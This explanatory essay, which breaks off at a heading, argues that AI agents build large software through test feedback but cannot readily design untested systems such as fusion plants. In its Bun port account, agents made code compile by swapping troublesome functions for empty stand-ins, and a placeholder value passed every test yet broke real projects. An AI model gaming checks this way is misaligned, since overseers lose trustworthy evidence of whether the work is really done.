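# Why AI is unlikely to build complex engineering systems from a single instruction: experiments, test feedback and planning in automated research

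## What it means to build something from one instruction

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop. It edits a file or runs a program, sees the result, and then chooses its next action. In late 2026, a software engineer can give an agent a one-line instruction, such as "make the app work offline", leave it alone for several hours, and come back to find dozens of files changed and the app working offline. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes how agents translated all of Bun, a large program for running JavaScript, into another programming language.

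Nobody can type "build me a fusion power plant" into an AI agent and get a working plant, or even drawings from which a construction firm could build one. This is only partly because the agent can't do physical work. Even if it controlled every factory on Earth, it would still need correct drawings. An agent gets software right largely by running it, finding out what is wrong and fixing it, but it can't run a plant that nobody has built.

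A fusion plant also has to do several difficult things at once. In a tokamak, the British programme's chosen design, magnets hold a ring of plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost their electrons. The Joint European Torus (JET) in Oxfordshire heated its plasma past 150 million degrees Celsius, according to *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes* (Griffin, Wallace and Brown, 2026), a study of the data that fusion researchers have and lack. At such temperatures deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, fuse and give off heat and fast neutrons. Tritium hardly exists in nature, so the plant must breed its own by letting the neutrons strike lithium in a blanket around the plasma. A coolant must carry the heat to turbines, which must generate more electricity than the plant's own magnets, heaters and pumps use. The neutrons also weaken the structure and make it radioactive, so robots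 have to do the repairs. UK Fusion Energy (2026), the government-backed company behind a prototype plant called STEP, speaks of thousands of highly complex systems that have to work as a single machine.

### Three meanings of "one-shot"

People use the word "one-shot" for both jobs, the app and the plant, and they mean at least three different things by it.

A single instruction means that a person asks once and does not step in again, though the AI may run as many of its own tests as it likes. One-shot, in the strict sense, means that the finished, working result comes out of one attempt, with no test results feeding back into it before delivery. A single build means that the thing is physically made only once.

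An agent can build a program from a single instruction without building it in one shot. Suppose someone asks an agent for a program that reads the dates off old invoices, and supplies 200 invoices whose correct dates are on file. The agent's first draft gets 61 of them wrong. The agent looks at the failures, edits the program and tests it again, repeating this until the forty-first draft passes. The person gave one instruction and received one working program, but the agent had used forty test results to improve it before anyone saw it. If the agent had been unable to run the tests, it would have delivered the first draft, with its 61 errors, even though its ability was the same.

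Those forty failures take twenty minutes at half a minute a run, and the user barely notices them. If each run took six months, which would be quick for a large machine, the same failures would take twenty years.

Fusion research already has a system that, like the invoice program, works from one instruction. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, a researcher can ask an agent in plain language to explore a change in the shape of a fuel capsule, the small pellet that lasers crush in the laboratory's kind of fusion. A single study from one such instruction typically involves tens of thousands of tests, all of them computer simulations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design*.

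A machine that is built only once can also be tested in stages. There will be only one STEP prototype, but a representative of the programme told Asia Times that its operators would begin with plasma alone, then probably demonstrate maintenance before the machine becomes significantly radioactive, and only then run the deuterium–tritium fuel needed to prove power output and tritium supply. (In that interview, 2040 is the date for first plasma, with power generation later; UK Fusion Energy's strategy has the plant "operational" in 2040.) The operators can act on the results of each stage, but with only one machine they cannot scrap it and start over.

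*Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay on superintelligent AI by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses "oneshotness" to describe attempts that nobody can repeat after a failure. Readers of the essay argued at length over whether people who talk this way also mean that nobody can learn anything beforehand. An attempt can be unrepeatable even if people can learn from tests before it. A space probe, for example, gets one launch, but its engineers first spend years shaking, freezing and baking its parts on the ground.

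### The test cycle

Engineers of every kind repeatedly design something, build it, test it and revise the design. One pass through these steps is a test cycle. How much a cycle costs and how much the engineer learns from the result both vary enormously, depending on what is being tested.

Software tests run the product itself, so the code that passes is the code the user gets. Building takes seconds or minutes, a failed run usually breaks nothing, and a thousand copies can run at once. But tests cover only some of the inputs a program will receive. The invoice program read 200 test invoices correctly, but it may fail on the next one if the date is in a corner that none of the others used.

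A simulator is a program that predicts how a design will behave, and its predictions are only as accurate as its physics and inputs. The gap between what it predicts and what the real system does is called model error, and running the simulator more often does not reduce it. If an agent simulates ten thousand magnets using the wrong stiffness for the steel, it will find the best magnet for steel of that stiffness, which may not be the best for the real steel. Simulation can also be slow. Griffin and colleagues, who interviewed 25 experts, write that a plasma simulation may take weeks on a massive supercomputer and many months for researchers without one, so people use approximations that are faster but less accurate.

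Tests on real hardware, unlike simulations, include all the physics, whether or not anyone understands it. But access is limited, since most plasma researchers run their experiments on about ten leading machines worldwide, and the results are hard to interpret. The sensors are noisy, some quantities have to be inferred, and when a measurement disagrees with a simulation, it is often unclear whether the measurement, the simulation or the theory behind both is wrong. A team may disagree about what failed in a plasma shot (one test run of a reactor), whereas a failed software test usually comes with a line number. *Fusion future*, from ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, describes a workshop where a speaker said that data is cheap and training expensive for language models, while the reverse is true for AI that learns from physical systems.

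### What makes a task cheap to verify

A task is easy to verify when a person or a program can recognise a right answer quickly and with little effort. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei lists five properties that make this possible: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks the solution's real quality, and the check can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them. Wei's "law" is that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He is writing about training, but the same properties also determine how much an agent can find out for itself halfway through a job.

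Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work in advance. With a good set of test cases, checking whether code is correct takes moments instead of a tedious read-through. The 200 invoices served this purpose for the date program because somebody had already established the right answers.

A fusion plant does well on part of Wei's list. Everyone agrees on what counts as success, since a meter at the grid connection will show whether the plant exports power, and its readings could be used to rank two plants. The plant does very badly on speed and on how many candidates can be tested, because results take years and no one is going to build a hundred plants to see which is best. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), has a shorter list of conditions for an AI to practise a task. It must be possible to start afresh, make many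 attempts and score them. Even starting afresh is difficult with a tokamak, because a disruption, a sudden loss of control over the plasma, can damage the machine.

So the plant is expensive to verify, even though people know what a good one would do. They can check whether it lights a town, whereas they can dispute for years whether a research idea was worth having, however much anyone spends on the question. One reader of *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expected AI to automate tasks that are expensive to verify much sooner than the other kinds, and the reasoning seems sound as far as it goes. More test machines and better simulators would make verification cheaper. A simulator that people could trust at power-plant conditions would do for fusion roughly what the 200 invoices did for the date program. But somebody has to establish the right answers first, which for a plasma means measuring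 it.

### The claim, and what would count against it

A testable version of the claim is that when a system has unmeasured physics and many interacting parts, a first design made without new test results will rarely work, no matter how skilled the designer is.

"Unmeasured physics" here means behaviour that the design depends on but that nobody has measured or can reliably calculate under the machine's operating conditions. Such gaps can last for decades. Experimenters identified H-mode, a state in which plasma holds its heat much better, in 1982, but a model that reliably predicts the heating power needed to reach it arrived only this year, according to *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026). "New test results" means new measurements of physical things. The designer may use any existing table, logbook or database and run any number of simulations,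 because a simulator works out the consequences of what people have already put into it.

*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, a 2023 post, made an earlier version of the claim. It argued that to build nanobots, even a superintelligent AI would need laboratories, prototypes and detailed reports of how the prototypes failed. The post acknowledges that an experienced engineer can design a complex circuit board and have it made with a good chance that it will work the first time. It explains that this is possible because other people have already tested the chips on the board, which behave very predictably within their specifications. Engineers rely on tests for ordinary materials too. A commenter quotes the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who observed that engineers don't calculate the tensile strength of a particular grade of steel, but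 look it up or pull on a sample until it breaks.

Yudkowsky, whose views the post attacks, answered that this style of argument would have led people in 2008 to rule out a solution to protein folding even by a superintelligence. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which is not a superintelligence, then learned to predict protein structures. The objection is good because it shows how badly people can misjudge what existing data contain. Still, AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a very large public collection of experimentally measured structures. By contrast, Griffin and colleagues found that the well-validated fusion datasets may hold as few as several hundred or a few thousand shots. They also found that most of JET's data is still raw, so how much a more capable analyst could learn from it remains an open question.

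*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the fullest case against the claim. It grants that very fast minds would sometimes have to wait for experimental results, then lists ways to reduce the wait. Most involve faster testing, such as finding a quicker test, running many rough tests in parallel, combining several into one, or building a device that does the experiments itself. These would shorten the work without contradicting the claim. Two others would contradict it. A good enough thinker may see that old observations already settle the matter, as the known drift in Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's theory of gravity before anyone photographed an eclipse to check it. Or the designer may consider the ten most likely possibilities for how the world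 works and build something that works in all of them.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026) places private companies' demonstration machines in the late 2020s and a pilot plant in the 2030s, and lists fuel breeding, materials and plasma performance among the gaps to close on the way. This plan is fair evidence of what human designers need, but rather weak evidence of what more capable designers would need.

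Stronger evidence against the claim would be a machine designed, by a human or an AI, to run far outside the conditions already measured, then built from the drawings without testing a prototype or any new component, that performed about as the drawings predicted. It would take several such successes, because one could be luck and the claim only says "rarely". It would also be evidence against the claim if two generations of AI worked from the same data and the newer one's first designs worked far more often, because ability would then be supplying what the claim says only measurement can. A second plant copied from a working one would not be evidence either way. Neither would a plant delivered by an agent that took one sentence from its user, then ordered its own prototypes and tested them for ten years.

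The claim can be tested before anyone builds a fusion power plant. Griffin and colleagues propose a competition in which AI models predict disruptions in future experimental campaigns, with a separate contest for predictions that carry over from one reactor to another. Models already predict past disruptions with high accuracy. If they could do the same for a new and more powerful machine before its first shot, that would cast doubt on the claim, at least for plasma.

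## How AI completes large software projects from short instructions

An agent working on a large programming job first needs a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run one part of the product and compare the result with the correct one. It uses the project's existing suite or, if there is none, writes its own. Then it changes some code, runs the suite and reads the failures. A typical failure message gives the test's name, the expected result, the actual result and the line where the program failed. The agent fixes that line, or the earlier error that caused the failure, and runs the whole suite again, because a fix in one place often breaks something in another. On a big job it may do this thousands of times.

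An existing program can give an agent many correct answers to check its code against, because the agent can run it on any input and see the output. ProgramBench, a benchmark that Meta released in May 2026, relies on this. The agent gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with its user documentation, and has six hours to write new code that behaves the same way. The original programs range from small utilities to the PHP interpreter. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, four leading agents used 23 to 34% of their actions to experiment with the original program. The research group Epoch AI runs a similar benchmark, and O'Connell (2026) reports in *MirrorCode* that AI can rebuild entire programs without access to their source code.

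### What served as the test in the Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He now works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025.

Rewriting Bun took him more than one instruction. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's usual patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide for the other copies. He then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. He watched the output for most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong, he changed the agents' instructions and let them fix the code. When he asked them to get everything to compile, they did so partly by replacing troublesome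 functions with empty stand-ins. He told the agents that reviewed the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and a few hours later the stand-ins stopped appearing.

At the peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and two other copies of Claude reviewed every line. When the translation was complete, none of the code ran, and this would have been the one-shot result if the agents had stopped there.

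The first useful feedback came from the Rust compiler, which turns Rust code into a program a computer can run. It rejects code with certain kinds of mistake, including many of the memory errors that had often caused problems in Bun. It listed about 16,000 errors, and up to 64 copies of Claude worked through them in parallel. Once the code compiled, it crashed on starting. The agents fixed that, then turned to Bun's test suite. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. A day and a half later, all the tests passed on Linux, though Windows took longer. By the end, the suite was making between 1.0 and 1.4 million checks on each operating system, and Sumner reports that nobody had skipped or deleted a test to make the suite pass.

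The agents had a compiler, a very large test suite, and the old program, whose source code the reviewers could compare with the new version file by file. The suite was usable only because Bun's developers happened to have written it in TypeScript, so it ran on the Rust version without translation. Like the 200 invoices with known dates, it was work that people had already done. The agents cost about $165,000, which doesn't include the cost of writing the suite's million checks.

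The port still introduced 19 known regressions, meaning it broke things that had worked before. One occurred because an agent used a placeholder value of 64 where the original code had 2,048, which cut the number of file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272. Every test passed, presumably because none involved a project that large, and then real projects hit the limit. However, the new version fixes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release. It is also in daily use. The programmer Simon Willison (Willison, 2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the version number of the then unreleased Rust edition inside it.

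### The same model with a better test

In a second Anthropic project, the model stayed the same while the tests improved. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for C, the language of the Linux operating system, from scratch and without internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux kernel and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He writes that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem.

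Early on, hundreds of independent tests were failing, so each agent could work on a different one. The agents got stuck when they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which is one huge task with effectively one result. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler he could trust, to compile a random majority of the kernel's files, and Claude's compiler for the rest. If the kernel ran, the fault was not in Claude's share of the files; if it didn't, he could compile more of them with GCC to narrow the search. Because this test helped locate bugs, each agent could fix a different one in different files, and they made progress again even though they were no more capable than before.

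That anecdote is telling, but a proper experiment would give one model the same jobs with and without the ability to run tests. *Vibenix* (2026) is a partial version of that experiment. It describes an agent that packages software for Nix, a system for installing programs, by attempting a build, reading the errors and trying again. When the researchers switched off every optional aid except the ability to read the source code, success rates still ranged from 52.8% for GPT-5-nano to 85.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. But the agent could still build and repair, so these results don't show how many packages the models would have got right at the first attempt. They do show that the model's ability matters too, since the weakest model had the same feedback as the best but its success rate was 33 percentage points lower.

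The loop of testing and revising code probably matters less for short tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found that agents are often several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, partly because they can write in one go code that a person would develop by trial and error.

In mathematics, proof checkers provide a stricter check than tests do in software. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, every step has to follow from earlier steps, proved theorems or axioms. When a step fails, Lean shows where, and what remains to be proved at that point. An AI can therefore try a thousand proofs without a mathematician telling it which one succeeded. An accepted proof also covers every case of the theorem, which no test suite can do for a program. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the one the mathematician had in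 mind. A mistake in a definition can make a hard theorem trivial, and Lean will accept the proof, so somebody still has to read the statement.

### Why mistakes are rarely fatal, and how long the tasks can get

A rough calculation shows that an agent can finish much longer projects if it catches and repairs more of its mistakes, even if it makes them just as often. Suppose it makes one serious mistake in each hour of work, measured by the time a person would need, and any mistake it misses ruins the project. If it misses one mistake in ten, it has an even chance of finishing a job of about seven hours. If better tests reduce that to one in a hundred, it has the same chance of finishing a job of about 69 hours, and at one in a thousand, nearly 700 hours. An agent that eventually found and repaired every mistake could finish a job of any size.

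An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The seven hours in the example would be a 50% time horizon. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in spring 2026 that for software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas, each doubling of the horizon was already coming more easily than the one before.

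Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) describes agents working on two projects of a size that would take people 3 to 30 person-years. Its author spent one to two hours writing guidance, much of it reusable, and occasionally reminded the agents to keep going or clean up their code. He estimated that they completed 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the resulting programs came close to or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but it lacked some features and had various bugs. He put the 50% horizon, the length of task that agents complete half the time, at somewhere between a month and several years for easy-to-verify software tasks. That is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, rather than the four times he had expected.

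These are one person's estimates, and nobody else can check them because he chose not to name the projects. But the Bun port and the C compiler make them believable.

Greenblatt explains the gap by arguing that easy verification helps both in training and during the job. Some tasks offer only the training benefit, because the developers can score the answer but the agent can't. He finds that performance drops sharply from tasks an agent can check for itself to tasks that only its developers can check, and drops much less from those to tasks that are hard for anybody to check. If he is right, getting results during the job helps more than verification in training does, which puts an agent at a disadvantage when it designs a machine that nobody can test yet.

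He expected that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on these tasks would be years to decades, but the 90% horizon would be only hours or days. The calculation above would make the 90% horizon about a seventh of the 50% one, so it can't fully explain a gap this large. He attributes the gap to differences between tasks. An agent that fails at a task tends to fail at it again. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying fixes occasional mistakes, but it does little for an agent that lacks an ability the task requires.

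METR tests AI models on a suite of software, machine-learning and security tasks. It pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, and the model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon took a little over six months to double from 2019 to 2025, and roughly three and a half months during 2025.

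In 2026 the best AI models became too capable for METR's task suite to measure reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting in January, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because the suite had few long tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged it to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. By May METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

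Statisticians have since found that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

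METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. It presents new evidence on the abilities that matter for AI research, which are also getting harder to measure, according to its full title. The update adds far longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgment. For instance, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Earlier that month, METR (2026) had called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but limited that claim to verifiable tasks.

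### Where the loop fails

Tests can miss what users need, and small gaps add up. Replit is a service on which people build apps by asking an agent for one feature after another. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had nine models build 17 web products this way, over 241 feature requests. Another agent tested each product only after it was finished, using it in a browser as a user would and following 544 test plans across the 17 products. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds passed every plan. With an average of 32 plans per product, a 2% failure rate spread at random would leave only about half the builds free of faults, so the failures seem to be slightly concentrated in some builds. The share of fully working builds is rising quickly. On the products that Replit has made public, it rose from 3% to 53% over three releases of one family of models.

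When nobody has prepared tests, people may have to test the software themselves. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes how two people checked a database application that Google's AI Studio had written from their specification. They tested every function by hand, typed what they found into the prompt box, and started again with the new version. Four passes took them more than 56 hours, while the AI worked for 3 hours and 19 minutes, so a model ten times as fast would have saved them very little time.

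A test suite is also a poor guide to whether the next person or agent will be able to work with the code. Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine leading models 69 chains of 5 to 15 requests. Each request was several hours' work and built on the agent's own earlier code, so a bad early decision stayed in the program. The best model completed 18.5% of the chains, and 38 chains were not completed by any model. Even an agent that got each step right about 85% of the time would do only about as well on chains of ten requests, because small failures accumulate quickly when nothing removes them. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) likewise found that quality problems built up as agents extended their own code.

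The C compiler had this problem too. Towards the end, new features and repairs frequently broke things that already worked, and Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining faults but did not fully succeed. Even with all its optimisations switched off, GCC produced more efficient code than this compiler did. Agents could no doubt have worked on speed and tidiness too, given good enough measures of them. Speed is easy to measure, but nobody has a reliable automatic measure of whether a design will still make sense after another year of changes.

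Some work needs ideas that a failed test doesn't supply. A test can show that version 38 is slower than version 37 without indicating that the whole approach is wrong. Besides the two large projects, Greenblatt gave his agents an AI research problem, to improve something that experts had already optimised well. The results were just as easy to verify, but the agents made only as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days, or a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and at deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

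The successes fit this pattern, since most involve things people have built before. Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, reviewed Claude's C compiler. According to Willison's summary, Lattner was generally impressed but thought the compiler was closer to a competent textbook implementation than an experimental research compiler. Lattner expects that AI will routinely translate and rewrite existing programs, leaving people to concentrate on design.

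Most paid work comes without a test suite, and the evidence on how well AI does such work is mixed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But agents have improved very quickly on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often their work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

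That rise is evidence against the view that agents succeed only where somebody has prepared a test. A model that can predict a client's requirements well enough can apparently do part of the checking itself, and a more capable model does it better. Even so, the more capable model fell short on more than half the projects, all of which human freelancers had already completed.

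## Why a new design rarely works the first time

A new machine can fail because somebody made a mistake, because two parts that work on their own interfere with each other, or because the design depends on a fact that nobody has measured. All three can happen to a pump that circulates coolant. An engineer might copy the length of a bolt wrongly, so that the casing leaks. The pump might turn fifty times a second, the rate at which a nearby bracket vibrates most easily, so that the bracket cracks although neither part is faulty. Or the coolant might slowly corrode through a seal made of a new alloy, at a rate nobody has measured because nobody has kept that alloy in that coolant for a year.

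More intelligence helps most with slips, since the drawings contain everything a checker needs to catch the wrong bolt. It helps less with the bracket. Anyone who thinks to check can calculate how it vibrates, but a large machine has a huge number of pairs of parts to consider, and nobody knows how to calculate some of the interactions. Intelligence helps least with the seal. A clever designer can estimate the corrosion rate, or use an alloy that people have already tested, but can't work out the actual rate from the drawings.

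### The arithmetic of slips

Suppose a design consists of 200 independent decisions, each 99% likely to be right. The chance that all 200 are right is 0.99^200, or about 13%, and the design contains two faults on average. If each round of testing finds and fixes 70% of the remaining faults, the chance of a faultless design rises to about 55% after one round, 84% after two and 95% after three.

A better designer needs fewer rounds of testing. One who gets 99.9% of decisions right has an 82% chance of producing a faultless design without any tests. The original designer would have to make 37 times fewer mistakes to do as well without tests as with three rounds of them. That would be hard for a person, but perhaps not for an AI that can check every decision a hundred times.

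| Chance that the design has no faults | No tests | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each decision 99% likely to be right | 13% | 55% | 84% | 95% |
| Each decision 99.9% likely to be right | 82% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| 99% likely, but one repair in five adds a new fault | 13% | 41% | 68% | 84% |

The number of test rounds needed also grows slowly with the size of the design. A design with 20,000 decisions, each 99% likely to be right, starts with about 200 faults and has almost no chance of working untested. Seven rounds of testing raise that chance above 95%, only four more rounds than a design with 200 decisions needs. If slips were the only problem, even very large machines would need few rounds, and fast automation of engineering would look easy.

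Mistakes are often not independent, because many decisions can rest on the same assumption. If the 200 decisions fall into ten groups of 20, and each group rests on one assumption that is 99% likely to be right, the chance of a faultless design is 90%, compared with 13% if mistakes were independent. But when an assumption is wrong, all 20 decisions that rest on it fail together. A backup pump built on the same wrong figure fails along with the main pump, and two reviewers who learned from the same handbook may both miss the mistake, as may two copies of the same AI model.

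Tests also find some faults more easily than others. The first round tends to catch the obvious ones, so the second may find well under 70% of what is left. If a team never runs its pump hot, repeating the test won't reveal the faults that appear only when it is hot. Repairs can also add faults, as they did towards the end of the C compiler project. The last row of the table shows the effect when one repair in five adds a fault. If repairs added more than one fault each on average, testing and repairing the design would leave it with more faults than before.

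### When every change makes work for somebody else

The number of interactions grows faster than the number of parts. A machine with 200 parts has 19,900 pairs of parts. If one pair in 10,000 interferes badly enough to spoil the design, the chance that no pair does is about 14%, much the same as for the slips. Doubling the number of parts gives nearly 80,000 pairs and lowers the chance to about 0.03%, whereas doubling the number of decisions would have lowered the chance for the slips only to nearly 2%.

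Engineers keep track of interactions with a table called a design structure matrix. *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development* (Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues, 1993) describes a table with the same list of design tasks down the side and across the top. Marks in a task's row show which other tasks it needs information from. The engineers then look for an order in which every task comes after the ones it depends on. This rarely works for the whole list, because some tasks need each other's results. Somebody has to guess one answer, work out the others from it, then correct the guess. Although the companies in the study were mostly redesigning existing products, the interactions between subsystems were often poorly understood and rarely known in advance.

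Smith and Eppinger (1995), in *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration*, replaced the marks with numbers so that they could calculate how much work has to be redone. One of their examples is a camera whose shutter, viewfinder, body and film mechanism are designed in four interdependent tasks. Completely redesigning the shutter, for example, means redoing 30% of the work on the viewfinder, and completely redesigning the body means redoing 40% of it. After each task has been done once, 90% of the work on the viewfinder and 90% of the work on the body must be redone because other parts have changed. That rework causes more rework. After a few passes, each pass involves about two-thirds as much work as the one before, so the rework tapers off, but by the end the team has done nearly four times the original work on the viewfinder.

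The ratio of two-thirds is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, a number that measures how strongly the tasks feed back on each other. If it were above one, each pass would create more work than it finished, and the team would never finish the design. Smith and Eppinger suggest that a team in this position should abandon the project or change the specification so that the tasks depend on each other less. Adding more or better engineers would speed up each pass, but the remaining work would still grow.

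They also studied the design of car brakes at General Motors. Of more than 100 design parameters, 28 formed a block in which each depended on others. The engineers believed that noise, pulsation and wear were causing the repeated redesigns, but the matrix suggested that the cause was stopping distance, which involves the car's deceleration, the force on the pedal and several other parameters. Even experienced engineers working on a mature product had misjudged which interactions caused the most redesign. An AI that could track all 28 parameters at once might well do better.

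But the brake engineers could not calculate many of the interactions. If they had understood them well enough, they could have simulated them and gone through the passes quickly. Instead, they had to run slow and expensive experiments. Intelligence only partly helps with interactions, because some of them, like these, are facts that nobody has measured.

Fusion designers have begun to use the same method. *Coordinating integration of multidisciplinary design analysis and optimisation codes* (Rutten, Etman and Warmer, 2026) presents a design structure matrix for PROCESS, a program that combines simple models of every part of a fusion plant and that designers have used for STEP. PROCESS has three tightly coupled groups of models, for the physics, the magnet coils and the rest of the plant. Empty cells in the matrix revealed assumptions that are hard to see in the code. For example, PROCESS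 calculates how much neutrons heat the magnets, but doesn't pass the result to the magnet model. Two of its models also calculate the width of the plasma layer near the wall separately, and PROCESS uses the two values for different purposes. A small change to the order of the calculations cut the number of model runs by 20 to 50%. Claude models wrote the software that extracted the matrix, under the researchers' close supervision, so AI is already helping engineers find interactions, at least those between pieces of software.

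### Why trial and error slows down

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models how interactions between parts affect the speed of improvement by trial and error. The model is about cost, but it applies to any performance measure that adds up across the parts.

In the simplest version, a machine has one part, whose cost lies between 0 and 1. Each trial draws a new cost at random from that range, and the designer keeps it if it is lower than the current one. When the current cost is c, a trial has a probability c of beating it, and a successful trial halves the cost on average. The average reduction per trial is therefore c × c/2 = c²/2. A quantity that shrinks at a rate proportional to its square eventually falls as 1/t, where t is the number of trials, so the designer has to double the total number of trials to halve the cost.

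Now suppose that changing any part affects d parts, counting itself. Each trial redraws the costs of all d parts, and the designer keeps the new costs only if their sum is lower. All d draws have to be low at once, so the chance of success is proportional to c^d (c multiplied by itself d times) instead of c. The average gain per trial is then proportional to c^(d+1), and the cost falls as 1/t^(1/d), a power law that gets flatter as d grows. Halving the cost takes eight times as many trials when d is 3 and 1,024 times as many when d is 10.

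The full formula also includes γ, which measures how hard the individual parts are to improve, and the cost falls as 1/t^(1/(γd)). In a typical industry, costs fall by about 20% each time total production doubles, which corresponds to a γd of about three. A machine with many parts takes longer to start improving, but the total number of parts does not appear in the exponent, so its long-run rate of improvement depends on how many other parts each one affects.

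In real machines, some parts affect many others and some affect few. Each part improves through whichever group of parts is easiest to change, and the part whose easiest group is hardest to change eventually holds back the whole machine. If there is only one such part, the machine's cost in the model barely improves for long periods, then drops sharply when a trial finally improves that part.

McNerney and colleagues point out that the designer in their model draws new costs at random, with no memory of earlier attempts and no knowledge of science, and that an intelligent designer should do better. They proposed comparing the matrices of real technologies with their historical rates of improvement, but did not do so. The model is best read as describing the part of the work where existing knowledge no longer helps and people have to try things.

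It also implies that increasing the number of trials a millionfold, say by running them in a simulator, cuts the cost a hundredfold if γd is three but only about fourfold if γd is ten. An engineer could gain more than that by redesigning the machine so that its parts affect each other less. Finding such a redesign takes intelligence, so this is probably the most promising way for a more capable AI to reduce the number of tests a machine needs. It won't always be possible, because in some machines the parts have to sit close together and share heat, vibration and magnetic fields.

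### Facts that only a test supplied

When engineers can't calculate what they need to know, they run tests, as they did with the F-1, the engine of the Saturn V moon rocket. Pressure waves could build up in its burning fuel, a problem called combustion instability. According to *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*, the engine's maker, Rocketdyne, spent two years on the problem and ran 2,000 tests on 210 designs for the injector, the part that sprays fuel into the engine. The engineers eventually found a design that didn't become unstable on its own. They couldn't be sure that it never would, so they set off a small bomb inside the running engine to start an instability.

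More intelligence might have cut the number of injector designs, because a better theorist might have learned more from the instrument readings that showed which pressure waves dominated, but someone still had to take those readings first. More recently, the National Ignition Facility, the laser-fusion machine at Lawrence Livermore, also behaved differently from what its designers had calculated.

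Designers can sometimes avoid depending on an unknown fact by leaving a margin. If nobody knows whether a seal will lose one millimetre a year or three, the engineer can make it thick enough for three. But margins add weight, take up space and cost money, and they can conflict. A thicker wall may survive corrosion but crack because it heats unevenly. Suppose a design depends on three unmeasured facts, and the designer has an even chance of guessing each one correctly. If margins can't cover the wrong guesses, the first version has a one-in-eight chance of working, even if the designer makes no other mistakes and understands every interaction.

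### How often chips work the first time

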